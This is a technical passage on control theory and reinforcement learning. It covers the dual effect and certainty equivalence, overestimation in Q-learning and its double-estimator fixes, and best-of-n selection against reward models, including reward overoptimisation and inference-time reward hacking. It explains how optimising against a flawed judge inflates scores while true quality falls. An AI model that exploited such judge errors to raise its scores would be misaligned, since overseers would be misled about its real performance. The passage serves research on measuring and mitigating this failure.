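Larger inputs always help the estimator in that system, but in others they can make its estimates worse. Corva gives the example of a sensor that becomes noisier as the state moves away from zero, with noise variance $1+x^2$. The state has a predicted variance of 2 before the reading. If the controller leaves the state at a predicted value of 0, the noise variance is 1 and the reading cuts the error variance to 0.67. If the controller moves the state to 2, the noise variance is 5 and the error variance falls only to 1.43. These figures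 use the noise level at the predicted state, a standard approximation. The dynamics are linear and the controller knows its own effect on the state exactly, so the dual effect comes entirely from the sensor.

### Does a dual effect rule out certainty equivalence?

Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 theorem held that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and possibly nonlinear sensors, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect. The "if" half is easy to accept, since a controller that can't influence the accuracy of future estimates has no reason to try to improve them.

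Derpich and Yüksel showed that certainty equivalence does not imply the absence of a dual effect. They found an error in the proof that it does, and gave a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal although the effect is present. They also proved that a weaker condition is enough for both certainty equivalence and separation. According to Wang and colleagues, this condition requires the error distribution to be independent of past controls only within a restricted class of control policies, while the original condition required it for all admissible policies.

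An example from networked control helps explain how a controller can influence the estimate but have no reason to do so. Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, consider a sensor that can send only one of a few symbols at each step. In one case, the symbol indicates whether the state is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6. The control moves the state relative to these thresholds, which affects how much information the symbol provides. With the thresholds fixed, the best first input differs from the certainty-equivalent one.

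But if the designer can also choose how the sensor encodes the state, certainty equivalence becomes optimal. Rabi and colleagues prove that the sensor's best strategy is to remove the known effect of the controls before it picks a symbol, much as the Kalman filter did in the room. This doesn't contradict the 1974 theorem, which assumes a fixed measurement rule.

In other systems, the dual effect makes separate design suboptimal. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves this for sensors whose readings depend on the product of the input and the state.

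Wang and colleagues looked for the reason at a single step. There, a controller minimises the immediate cost plus the expected future cost, which depends on the new mean and variance. Suppose the future cost is $J(m,P)=m^2+\lambda P$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on remaining uncertainty. An input that reduces the variance by $\eta$ saves $\lambda\eta$. But the reading also moves the mean, by a random amount with variance $\eta$, which raises the average of $m^2$ by $\eta$. The expected future cost therefore changes by

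$$\eta-\lambda\eta=(1-\lambda)\,\eta.$$

When $\lambda=1$ the two effects cancel, and the certainty-equivalent input is best even though it changes the posterior variance. The best input is usually larger than the certainty-equivalent one when $\lambda>1$ and usually smaller when $\lambda<1$.

With $\lambda=1$, the future cost $m^2+P$ is simply the expected value of $\theta^2$. Observations can reveal more about $\theta$, but on average they don't change the expected value of anything that depends only on $\theta$. Wang and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that the expected future cost is unaffected by learning exactly when it is the average of some fixed function of $\theta$. They express this as the heat equation from physics:

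$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=\frac12\frac{\partial^2J}{\partial m^2}.$$

Their result covers only one step with a given future cost, so it doesn't prove that certainty equivalence is optimal over a whole horizon. It isn't optimal in the ten-step example, because the cost of the final step is $P$ alone, with no $m^2$ term to offset the benefit of a smaller variance.

Although certainty equivalence is optimal for control here, a team that uses one model for both control and evaluation can't infer from good steering that the steering leaves its evaluator's accuracy unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, an input of 0.1 leaves a variance of 0.990 for $\theta$, while an input of 3 leaves 0.1. The difference doesn't help the controller, but it matters to anyone who wants to report $\theta$ accurately.

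### Frozen reward models

The definition assumes an estimator that updates on a record of readings, so applying it to a reward model takes some care. A frozen reward model doesn't update, so steering can change its errors only by changing which answers it scores.

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers correctly on average but overrates flattering ones by 4 points, and that each score also has random error with variance 1. As steering makes flattery more common, the errors change as follows:

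| Share of flattering answers | Average error | Variance of the error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 17 |

As the share of flattering answers grows, the variance rises and then falls. When every answer is flattering, the variance is the same as when none are, but the scores are 4 points too high. Checking only the variance, as the second-order definition does, would miss the worst case in the table.

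The classical definition can leave out the average error because its estimate is the mean of the state given the record, which is correct on average by construction. A reward model's score has no such guarantee, so a team has to measure its average error separately. An estimator that had learned the 4-point error and could detect flattery would subtract the error from the score, but a frozen reward model can't learn to do this from the answers it scores.

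Whether a frozen reward model has a dual effect therefore depends on how broadly one uses the term. Steering affects the errors the model will make on future answers. But the model doesn't learn from those answers, so the controller gains nothing from the experimentation that was central to Feldbaum's idea.

### Reward models that keep learning

If people label the policy's answers and the reward model trains on those labels, steering also has the classical dual effect, because it determines which data the reward model receives. The unknown-gain system roughly illustrates this. Let $\theta$ be the value people place on an extra hundred words, let $u$ be the difference in length between two answers in hundreds of words, and let $y$ be a person's rating of how much better the longer one is. Assume that $\theta$ has a prior variance of 1 and that the rating noise also has variance 1.

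After 100 comparisons, the variance of $\theta$ is about 0.01 if the answers in each pair differ by 100 words, 0.5 if they differ by 10 words, and remains 1 if they have the same length. A policy trained hard on a mistaken belief that longer is better may end up writing answers of equal length. The comparisons then contain no information about length, so the mistake can persist for much the same reason that a turned-off controller stays off.

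The exact numbers wouldn't apply to real preference data, where people usually pick the better answer and don't rate the difference. With such data, a very large difference can also provide little information, because nearly everyone picks the same answer.

Steering can also improve the data. If people labeled 100 answers from the policy with 2% flattery, about two would be flattering, and the estimate of the 4-point error would have a standard error of about 0.71. At 50% flattery, 50 would be flattering, and the standard error would be 0.14. The same steering that raised a frozen model's mean squared error from 1.32 to 9 would give a learning model much better evidence for correcting itself. This works only if the labels come from people or another source that doesn't share the reward model's bias toward flattery.

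### Suboptimal controllers and unreliable judges

A controller can do badly even when the estimator it relies on gives an accurate report. In the ten-step example, certainty equivalence had a total cost of 10, which a single trial would have reduced to 6.5 or less. Yet the estimator's forecast, an expected cost of 1 per step, matched the true average over the possible gains. The opposite happened in the room with the faulty thermometer, where the controller did as well as the readings allowed but the filter's report was wrong.

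The two failures can still be connected, because a controller that never experiments can keep a bad estimate from being corrected. The forecast loss of 1 per step is right only as an average over the prior. If the gain is actually 2, the loss at an input of zero is 4 per step, and no number of readings at that input will reveal the error.

However, experiments don't fix every fault in a judge. Suppose the sensor in the unknown-gain system always reads $b$ too high and the estimator doesn't allow for this. If the controller keeps applying the same input $u$, the estimate settles at $\theta+b/u$, while the estimator's calculated variance shrinks towards zero. Alternating between $u$ and $-u$ removes the error, because the offset raises the estimate in one case and lowers it in the other. The calculated variance is the same under both plans, so it can't be used to tell which estimate is right.

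## Q-learning with one network for choosing and valuing actions

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Watkins proposed in 1989, picks the highest of several noisy estimates at every step, which the controller did not have to do in the insulated room or the unknown-gain system. It then trains on the estimate it picked, so it uses the same learned values to choose an action and to estimate how good that action is.

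### The update and its two roles

An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, observes a state $s$ (the screen), takes an action $a$ (a joystick move) and receives a reward $r$ (points). The action value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ now and the best actions afterwards. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. $Q$ is a table in small problems and a neural network, called a Q-network, in large ones.

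When an action leads to a new state $s'$, Q-learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the highest estimated value in the next state is 10 and $\gamma=0.9$. The target is then $1+0.9\times10=10$, and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.5. The reward comes from the environment, but the next state's value is another of the agent's own estimates. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping.

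The double role is inside the maximum, which we can write as

$$\max_{a'}Q(s',a')=Q\bigl(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

The inner $Q$ chooses the action, as a controller would, and the outer $Q$ supplies its value, as an evaluator would. Because they are the same function, an error that makes an action look good enough to choose also inflates its reported value.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

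Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Every estimate is right on average. But the chance that all ten fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density, so the highest of them averages

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\cdot10\,\Phi(x)^9\varphi(x)\,dx\approx1.54.$$

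*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions. Its figures, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), rise from 0.56 for two options to 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

The proof that unbiased estimates never lead to underestimation on average is short. Let $\hat v$ be the estimates and $v$ the true values, let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and let $j$ be the option that is really best. Then $\hat v_{i^*}\ge\hat v_j$ and $v_{i^*}\le v_j$, so

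$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_j-v_j.$$

The right-hand side averages 0, so the left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen option, averages at least 0.

Now suppose that one set of estimates, A, picks the action and another set, B, with independent errors, supplies its value. In the ten-action example, the reported value averages 0 because B's error on an action is independent of whether A picks it. If the errors of A and B on the same action have correlation $\rho$, the average is $1.54\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves half of the bias.

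Correlation between the errors on different actions reduces the bias. If all ten estimates are too high or too low by the same amount, picking the highest adds no bias. The bias depends on how much the errors differ between actions and whether the evaluator has the same errors as the selector.

Errors don't have to be random to cause overestimation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if the estimates for $m$ equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C=1$, that is a third. They also fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled states, using different samples for each of ten actions. The highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves fitted the samples better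 but made the overestimation worse, because their errors between samples were larger.

### How bootstrapping passes the bias on

Suppose every reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, all ten actions in a state lead to the same next state, and each estimate has a new error with standard deviation 1. In the last state where the agent has a choice, the highest estimate averages 1.54. One step earlier, every target is about 1.4 too high, and picking the highest of ten new estimates adds 1.54, for a total of about 2.9. Over a long chain, the total approaches $1.54/(1-0.9)=15.4$.

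More data reduces the errors, and Q-learning with a table of values converges to the correct values under standard conditions, but this can take very long. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that in a simple problem with $k$ actions, rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ episodes, the overestimate is at least of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k\log k}/\sqrt n$, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

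*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) used roulette to show how large the bias can get. The agent could choose among 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, and one action that ended the game with a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a standard step size, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The correct value is about minus 5 cents if the agent leaves after one bet. The narrow range shows that no single outlier caused the problem. An agent that acted on these estimates would never leave the table, because the error inflated the values of the bets but not the value of leaving, which the agent knew.

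### Choosing with one set and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and uses each experience to update only one of them, picked at random. When it updates $Q^A$, that table chooses the next action and $Q^B$ values it:

$$Q^A(s,a)\leftarrow Q^A(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\,Q^B\bigl(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q^A(s',a')\bigr)-Q^A(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The roles swap when it updates $Q^B$. In the roulette problem, double Q-learning came close to the correct values much more quickly.

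The double estimator can also be biased, but downward. Van Hasselt proved that when the estimates are independent and unbiased, the value it gives equals, on average, the true value of the action chosen. That average can't exceed the value of the best action, and it is lower whenever the estimates sometimes lead to a worse choice. This bias matters for Q-learning, which needs the value of the best action, but not for someone judging a finished policy, who needs the value of the action the policy chooses.

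Two examples with independent errors of standard deviation 1 show the difference. The last row is for a later method that reports the smaller of the two estimates:

| Average value | Ten actions, all worth 0 | Two actions, worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action, true value | 0 | 1 |
| Action chosen, true value | 0 | 0.76 |
| Set A chooses and values | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| Set A chooses, set B values | 0 | 0.76 |
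| Set A chooses, smaller of A and B | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Better control also doesn't guarantee accurate values. Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning in a small grid where each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly any closer than Q-learning's to the true value of about 0.36.

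### Double DQN on Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 replaced Q-learning's table of action values with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from screen images. To keep the training targets stable, DQN computed them with a target network, an older copy of the current network that was refreshed every 10,000 steps. The target network both chose and valued the next action. In Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues used the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it, which required no additional network.

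"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compares DQN with Double DQN on 49 Atari games, training both for 200 million frames per game with the same settings. It measures overestimation by comparing the network's average value estimate with the discounted reward that the trained agent earned. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts, and Double DQN's were much closer to the rewards earned. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply, so the estimates alone would have wrongly suggested that the agent was improving.

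The median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. When the agents started from positions in a human expert's games, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. But scores fell in 18 of the 49 games in the first comparison, including Centipede, from 63% to 21%. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated the value of its policy.

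Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN removed only part of the bias. Across 57 games, it still overestimated action values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Its target network is an old copy of the network that chooses actions, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two value functions that supply each other's targets, as in the 2010 method. This reduced overestimation relative to Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and raised scores in 47.

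### Clipped estimates and their pessimism

An agent with continuous actions, such as a robot, can't list every action and pick the one with the highest value. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to value them. Training adjusts the actor along the critic's gradient, which still pushes it toward actions the critic overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that Double DQN's approach barely helped with actor-critic methods because the actor changes slowly, leaving the current and older critics too similar to give independent estimates.

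Two separately trained critics worked better but still overestimated, because they learned from the same stored experience and from each other's targets. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the smaller of the two values in a method called TD3:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the actor's choice plus a little noise. This is clipped double Q-learning. It can't raise a target above what a single critic would give, but if both critics overrate an action by the same amount, the minimum is just as wrong. Removing the clipping from TD3 cut the average return on a simulated four-legged robot from about 4,185 to 850. On another robot, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

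The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches taking the minimum of two critics as part of soft actor-critic, another widely used method. It gives the usual argument for pessimism, that underestimation may slow learning, whereas overestimation can push the actor towards actions that look better than they are. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, offers some theoretical support from ordinary Q-learning. Positive errors can grow through the maximum over actions, and Lee proves a tighter bound for negative errors. These are upper bounds, so individual runs may not show the same asymmetry.

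Pessimism can also worsen the data an actor collects. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the actor in simulated control tasks, in some cases to 1% of its usual number of weights. The critics then underestimated values, and the actors explored less and collected worse data, somewhat like the cautious controller that stopped experimenting. Replacing the minimum of the two critics' estimates with their mean or maximum often improved performance, sometimes beyond that of a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

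Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, showed how underestimation can also keep an agent with a double estimator on a poor policy. In their example, an agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1.1 per step or move permanently to one that gives 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, staying forever is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. If the agent's current estimate for both options is near 100, random errors of up to 1 in either direction make it choose to stay only about 62% of the time. The double estimator correctly values this policy at 100.16, and training on that value leaves the estimate unchanged. The agent can therefore keep following this policy when one worth 110 is available.

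### What independence costs

Nagarajan and colleagues varied how much of the network their two value functions shared. In the standard version, the functions shared every layer except the output layer. Giving each function its own network reduced overestimation so much that the values were often too low. The version with separate networks had a 23% gain in average score over Double DQN, compared with 31% for the standard version.

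In a further test on 11 games, each value function also learned from its own half of the experience. Overestimation fell again, but agents with separate networks played substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that learning from different data requires each network to generalise more, and that shared layers may make this easier. Sharing layers therefore left the two functions with more errors in common but improved the agents' play. A team that splits its human labels between two reward models faces a similar trade-off.

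The choice of method matters more when there are more actions. In the experiments in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), double Q-learning underestimated values, most other existing methods overestimated them, and both errors grew with the number of actions. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, though steering compares only some of them.

### Real rewards and frozen reward models

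Unlike a frozen reward model, a Q-network can be corrected by the agent's experience. If it overrates an action, the agent tries that action more often, receives the real reward and lowers the estimate. Van Hasselt noted that this helps ordinary Q-learning.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested learning without this feedback. Two Double DQN agents trained on the same data in the same order, but only one, the active agent, chose the actions that produced the data. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. In about 12 of 57 games it strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

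When the passive agent used the active agent's training targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem and that the main cause is poor extrapolation to actions that are rare in the data. Reward models also extrapolate poorly under distribution shift.

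Acting on a Q-network's estimates doesn't always correct the errors in them. According to *DisCor* (2020), this correction can fail when the agent trains on a uniform sample of its past experience, which is common practice.

A frozen reward model has one advantage over a Q-network, since it doesn't train on its own scores. Selection can still inflate the score of a chosen answer, but the inflation can't build up inside the model as it did in the roulette problem.

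The Atari experiments also had an independent measure of performance, since the researchers ranked the agents by points earned in the game rather than by the Q-networks' own estimates. Those points revealed DQN's overestimation without any human labels, but most chatbot answers have no comparable score.

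## Choosing the best of n answers with a reward model

Best-of-$n$ sampling scores $n$ answers to a prompt with a reward model (or sometimes a probe) and returns the highest-scoring one. It is the simplest way to steer with a score. With a few assumptions, one can calculate how much the selected answer's score overstates its quality and what score a second judge would give it.

### A worked example with 16 answers

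Suppose the true quality $q$ of an answer is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is $s=q+e$, where the error $e$ has the same distribution and is independent of $q$. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of $1.77\times1.41\approx2.50$.

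Half of the winner's average score is error, as with the answer that scored 3 points above average, so the winner's true quality averages 1.25. A random answer would average 0, so selection does improve quality, but by only half as much as the score indicates. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, the winner's whole lead was error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula. Let $h^2$ be the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores and $\kappa_n$ the average highest value of $n$ standard normal draws. The winner's score then overstates its quality by

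$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n,$$

which in the example is $0.5\times1.41\times1.77\approx1.25$. A team that knew $h^2$ could correct the score, but it can't learn $h^2$ by scoring the winner again, because a frozen model gives the same text the same score.

Selection can bias a score even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change to a chatbot lowers its quality by 1 point, the measurement has a standard error of 1 point, and the team adopts the change only if the measured effect is positive. The change passes about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is on average 1.53 points too high, so the team measures an average gain of about 0.5 points despite the true loss of 1.

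### What a second judge would report

Now let a second judge score the same winners. Its errors also have variance 1, and their correlation with the first model's errors is $\rho$. The first model's error on a winner averages 1.25, so the second judge's error averages $1.25\rho$ and its reading averages

$$1.25\,(1+\rho).$$

The second model's estimate of the improvement is 1.25 at $\rho=0$, which is correct, and 2.00 at $\rho=0.6$. A team that saw 2.50 from the first model and 2.00 from the second might think that most of the 2.50 was real, when the true improvement is 1.25, half of the first model's estimate.

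A fairly small number of human ratings could settle the matter. If the raters' errors have variance 1 and are unrelated to the reward model's, the average rating of 100 winners has a standard error of about 0.13, small enough to tell 1.25 from 2.00. A less accurate independent judge would also work if its errors average zero, but one with an error variance of 4 would need to rate about 280 winners for the same precision.

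The selecting model also becomes worse at ranking. Suppose the team compares winners from different prompts and the scores are on the same scale for every prompt. The variance of the scores falls from 2 among random answers to about 0.59 among winners, because all the winners scored highly. Their true quality still has a variance of about 0.65, down from 1. Most of the remaining differences in quality don't show up in the scores:

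| Judge | Pairs of random answers ranked correctly | Pairs of winners ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model that picked the winners | 75% | About 66% |
| Independent judge with equally large errors | 75% | About 72% |

So even if the team could correct the average score, it would still have reason to use another judge to decide which winning answers people should check.

### How the tails of the error matter

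With normally distributed errors, increasing $n$ always improves the winner's true quality, though by less and less. In the example, it rises from 1.25 at $n=16$ to about 2.29 at $n=1{,}000$. This improvement depends on very large errors being very rare.

To see why, suppose half of all answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. A right answer needs an error of 4 to score 5, while a wrong one needs an error of 5. If the errors are normal with variance 1, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so an answer that scores 5 is almost certainly right. If the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, the two errors are more nearly equal in likelihood and the score says little about the answer. The chance that an answer with a given score is right is:

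| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Normal, but twice as spread out for wrong answers | 67% | 1.5% | Nearly 0% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that the first three patterns hold generally when true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As $n$ grows, the winner's quality approaches the best possible value, levels off above the average of unselected answers, or falls back to that average. They also covered the last row, where the size of the errors depends on quality and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random even though the errors are normal. In one of their simulations of this case, the winner's true quality declined at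 large $n$ although the score's ranking accuracy was 83%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for training with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from the original. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while staying very close to the original policy and performing no better. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

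Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot answers scores that were roughly normally distributed. This is some evidence against heavy-tailed errors, but they acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, in which case a decline is possible even without heavy tails (last row of the table).

Gui and colleagues found declines of this sort in real data. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing programs. With a Starling-7B reward model, the share of correct programs fell by 16.5 percentage points as $n$ rose from 1 to 32. It fell by 7.6 points with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, so size didn't prevent the problem.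 In the other 59 combinations, the top eighth was no worse than average, so best-of-n at this scale seems safe for most of these models and tasks.

### Measuring overoptimisation against a gold model

The standard experiment on this question comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models. The researchers treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They steered policies with the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

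They measured the amount of steering by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 1.35 at $n=16$ and 2.43 at $n=1{,}000$. The gold score followed different curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly that rise slows. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both values. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

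Past the peak, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and so a higher peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from steering than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at about the same distance, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score.

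Independent normal errors never make true quality fall, so the worked example must leave out something that contributes to the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. They also warn that their setup may not carry over to human preferences, for instance because two reward models can have more in common with each other than with people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the trained reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion, and $n$ went up to 8,192. As they raised the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If that trend continued, another gain of the same size would require raising $M$ to about 1.2 billion.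 The results clearly rule out growth in line with $\sqrt M$, but for the smallest reward model they don't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

### When to stop adding answers

Let $u$ be an answer's percentile among the reward model's scores, from 0 to 1, and let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. The winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$, so its true quality averages

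$$V(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, this average depends more and more on the top of the range. At $n=64$, nearly half of winners come from the top 1% of scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the slope of $r(u)$ at the two ends of the range to work out when a decline must happen. If quality falls as the score approaches its maximum, the winner's true quality must eventually decline as $n$ grows.

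Take $r(u)=u-0.5u^{20}$. Quality rises until about the 89th percentile and then falls, until the highest-scoring answers are no better than the median. The integral gives

$$V(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{2(n+20)},$$

which is 0.48 at $n=1$, 0.75 at $n=8$, 0.72 at $n=16$ and 0.60 at $n=64$. The winner's average percentile rises throughout, so a team with access only to the reward model's scores would see steady improvement.

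Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. It solves for the $n$ at which the slope of $V$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

In the example, the solution is about 7.8, so the team should generate eight answers. HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that picks an answer at random but is more likely to pick one with a higher score. In a test where the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, this rule beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around $n=50$ onward.

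Khalaf and colleagues state that $V(n)$ has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose we add $0.5u^{1000}$ to the true reward in the example, which makes a tiny group of the highest-scoring answers excellent. $V(n)$ is then 0.75 at $n=8$, falls to 0.63 at $n=64$ and rises to 0.76 at $n=1{,}000$. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that $V(n)$ can't have more turning points than $r(u)$. So if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, $V(n)$ has at most one peak, and stopping there is correct.

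The method needs true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking from a stronger reward model or a language model used as judge. If a team used the original reward model for this, $r(u)$ would keep rising up to the highest scores, and the team would never stop raising $n$. The team also needs true scores for enough answers per prompt. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until $n$ approaches 1,000, so a test with 32 answers per prompt can't show that $n=1{,}000$ is safe.

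Gui and colleagues tested a similar rule. They used half of the labeled prompts to choose a limit on $n$ and the other half to check it. In the six faulty combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers, since a reward model is more likely to be wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state on ordinary answers. The prediction is poor when an answer is unlike those in the training data, so they used the size of the prediction error as a penalty:

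$$s_{\text{cautious}}=s-\lambda\,\lVert \hat h-h\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the reward model's hidden state, $\hat h$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They sampled up to 512 answers per prompt from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and checked the winners against answer keys. The small network had seen only answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best $n$ and then at $n=512$:

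| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two test sets, leaving out the reward model's score worked best, which suggests that the score made the selection worse there. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the answer that the reward model scored highest was wrong and in the wrong format, and they suggest that the format probably made it look unusual. A wrong answer that looked ordinary would get little or no penalty.

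When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's hidden states with those of a random network, accuracy at $n=512$ was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% using the reward model's own hidden states at the same penalty strength. So a reward model's hidden states can contain information about where its own score is unreliable. This makes a shared model safer as a controller, but the evidence that the penalty worked came from the answer keys.

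*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the amount of caution for each prompt by estimating the shape of the upper tail from the scores alone, so it needs no labels. But a different score-only measure, the spread of the top scores, did worse than chance when Gui and colleagues used it to predict harmful selection.

### What makes a second judge independent

A judge from a different company may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. These percentages show that errors are far from independent,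 though they aren't values of $\rho$. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys.

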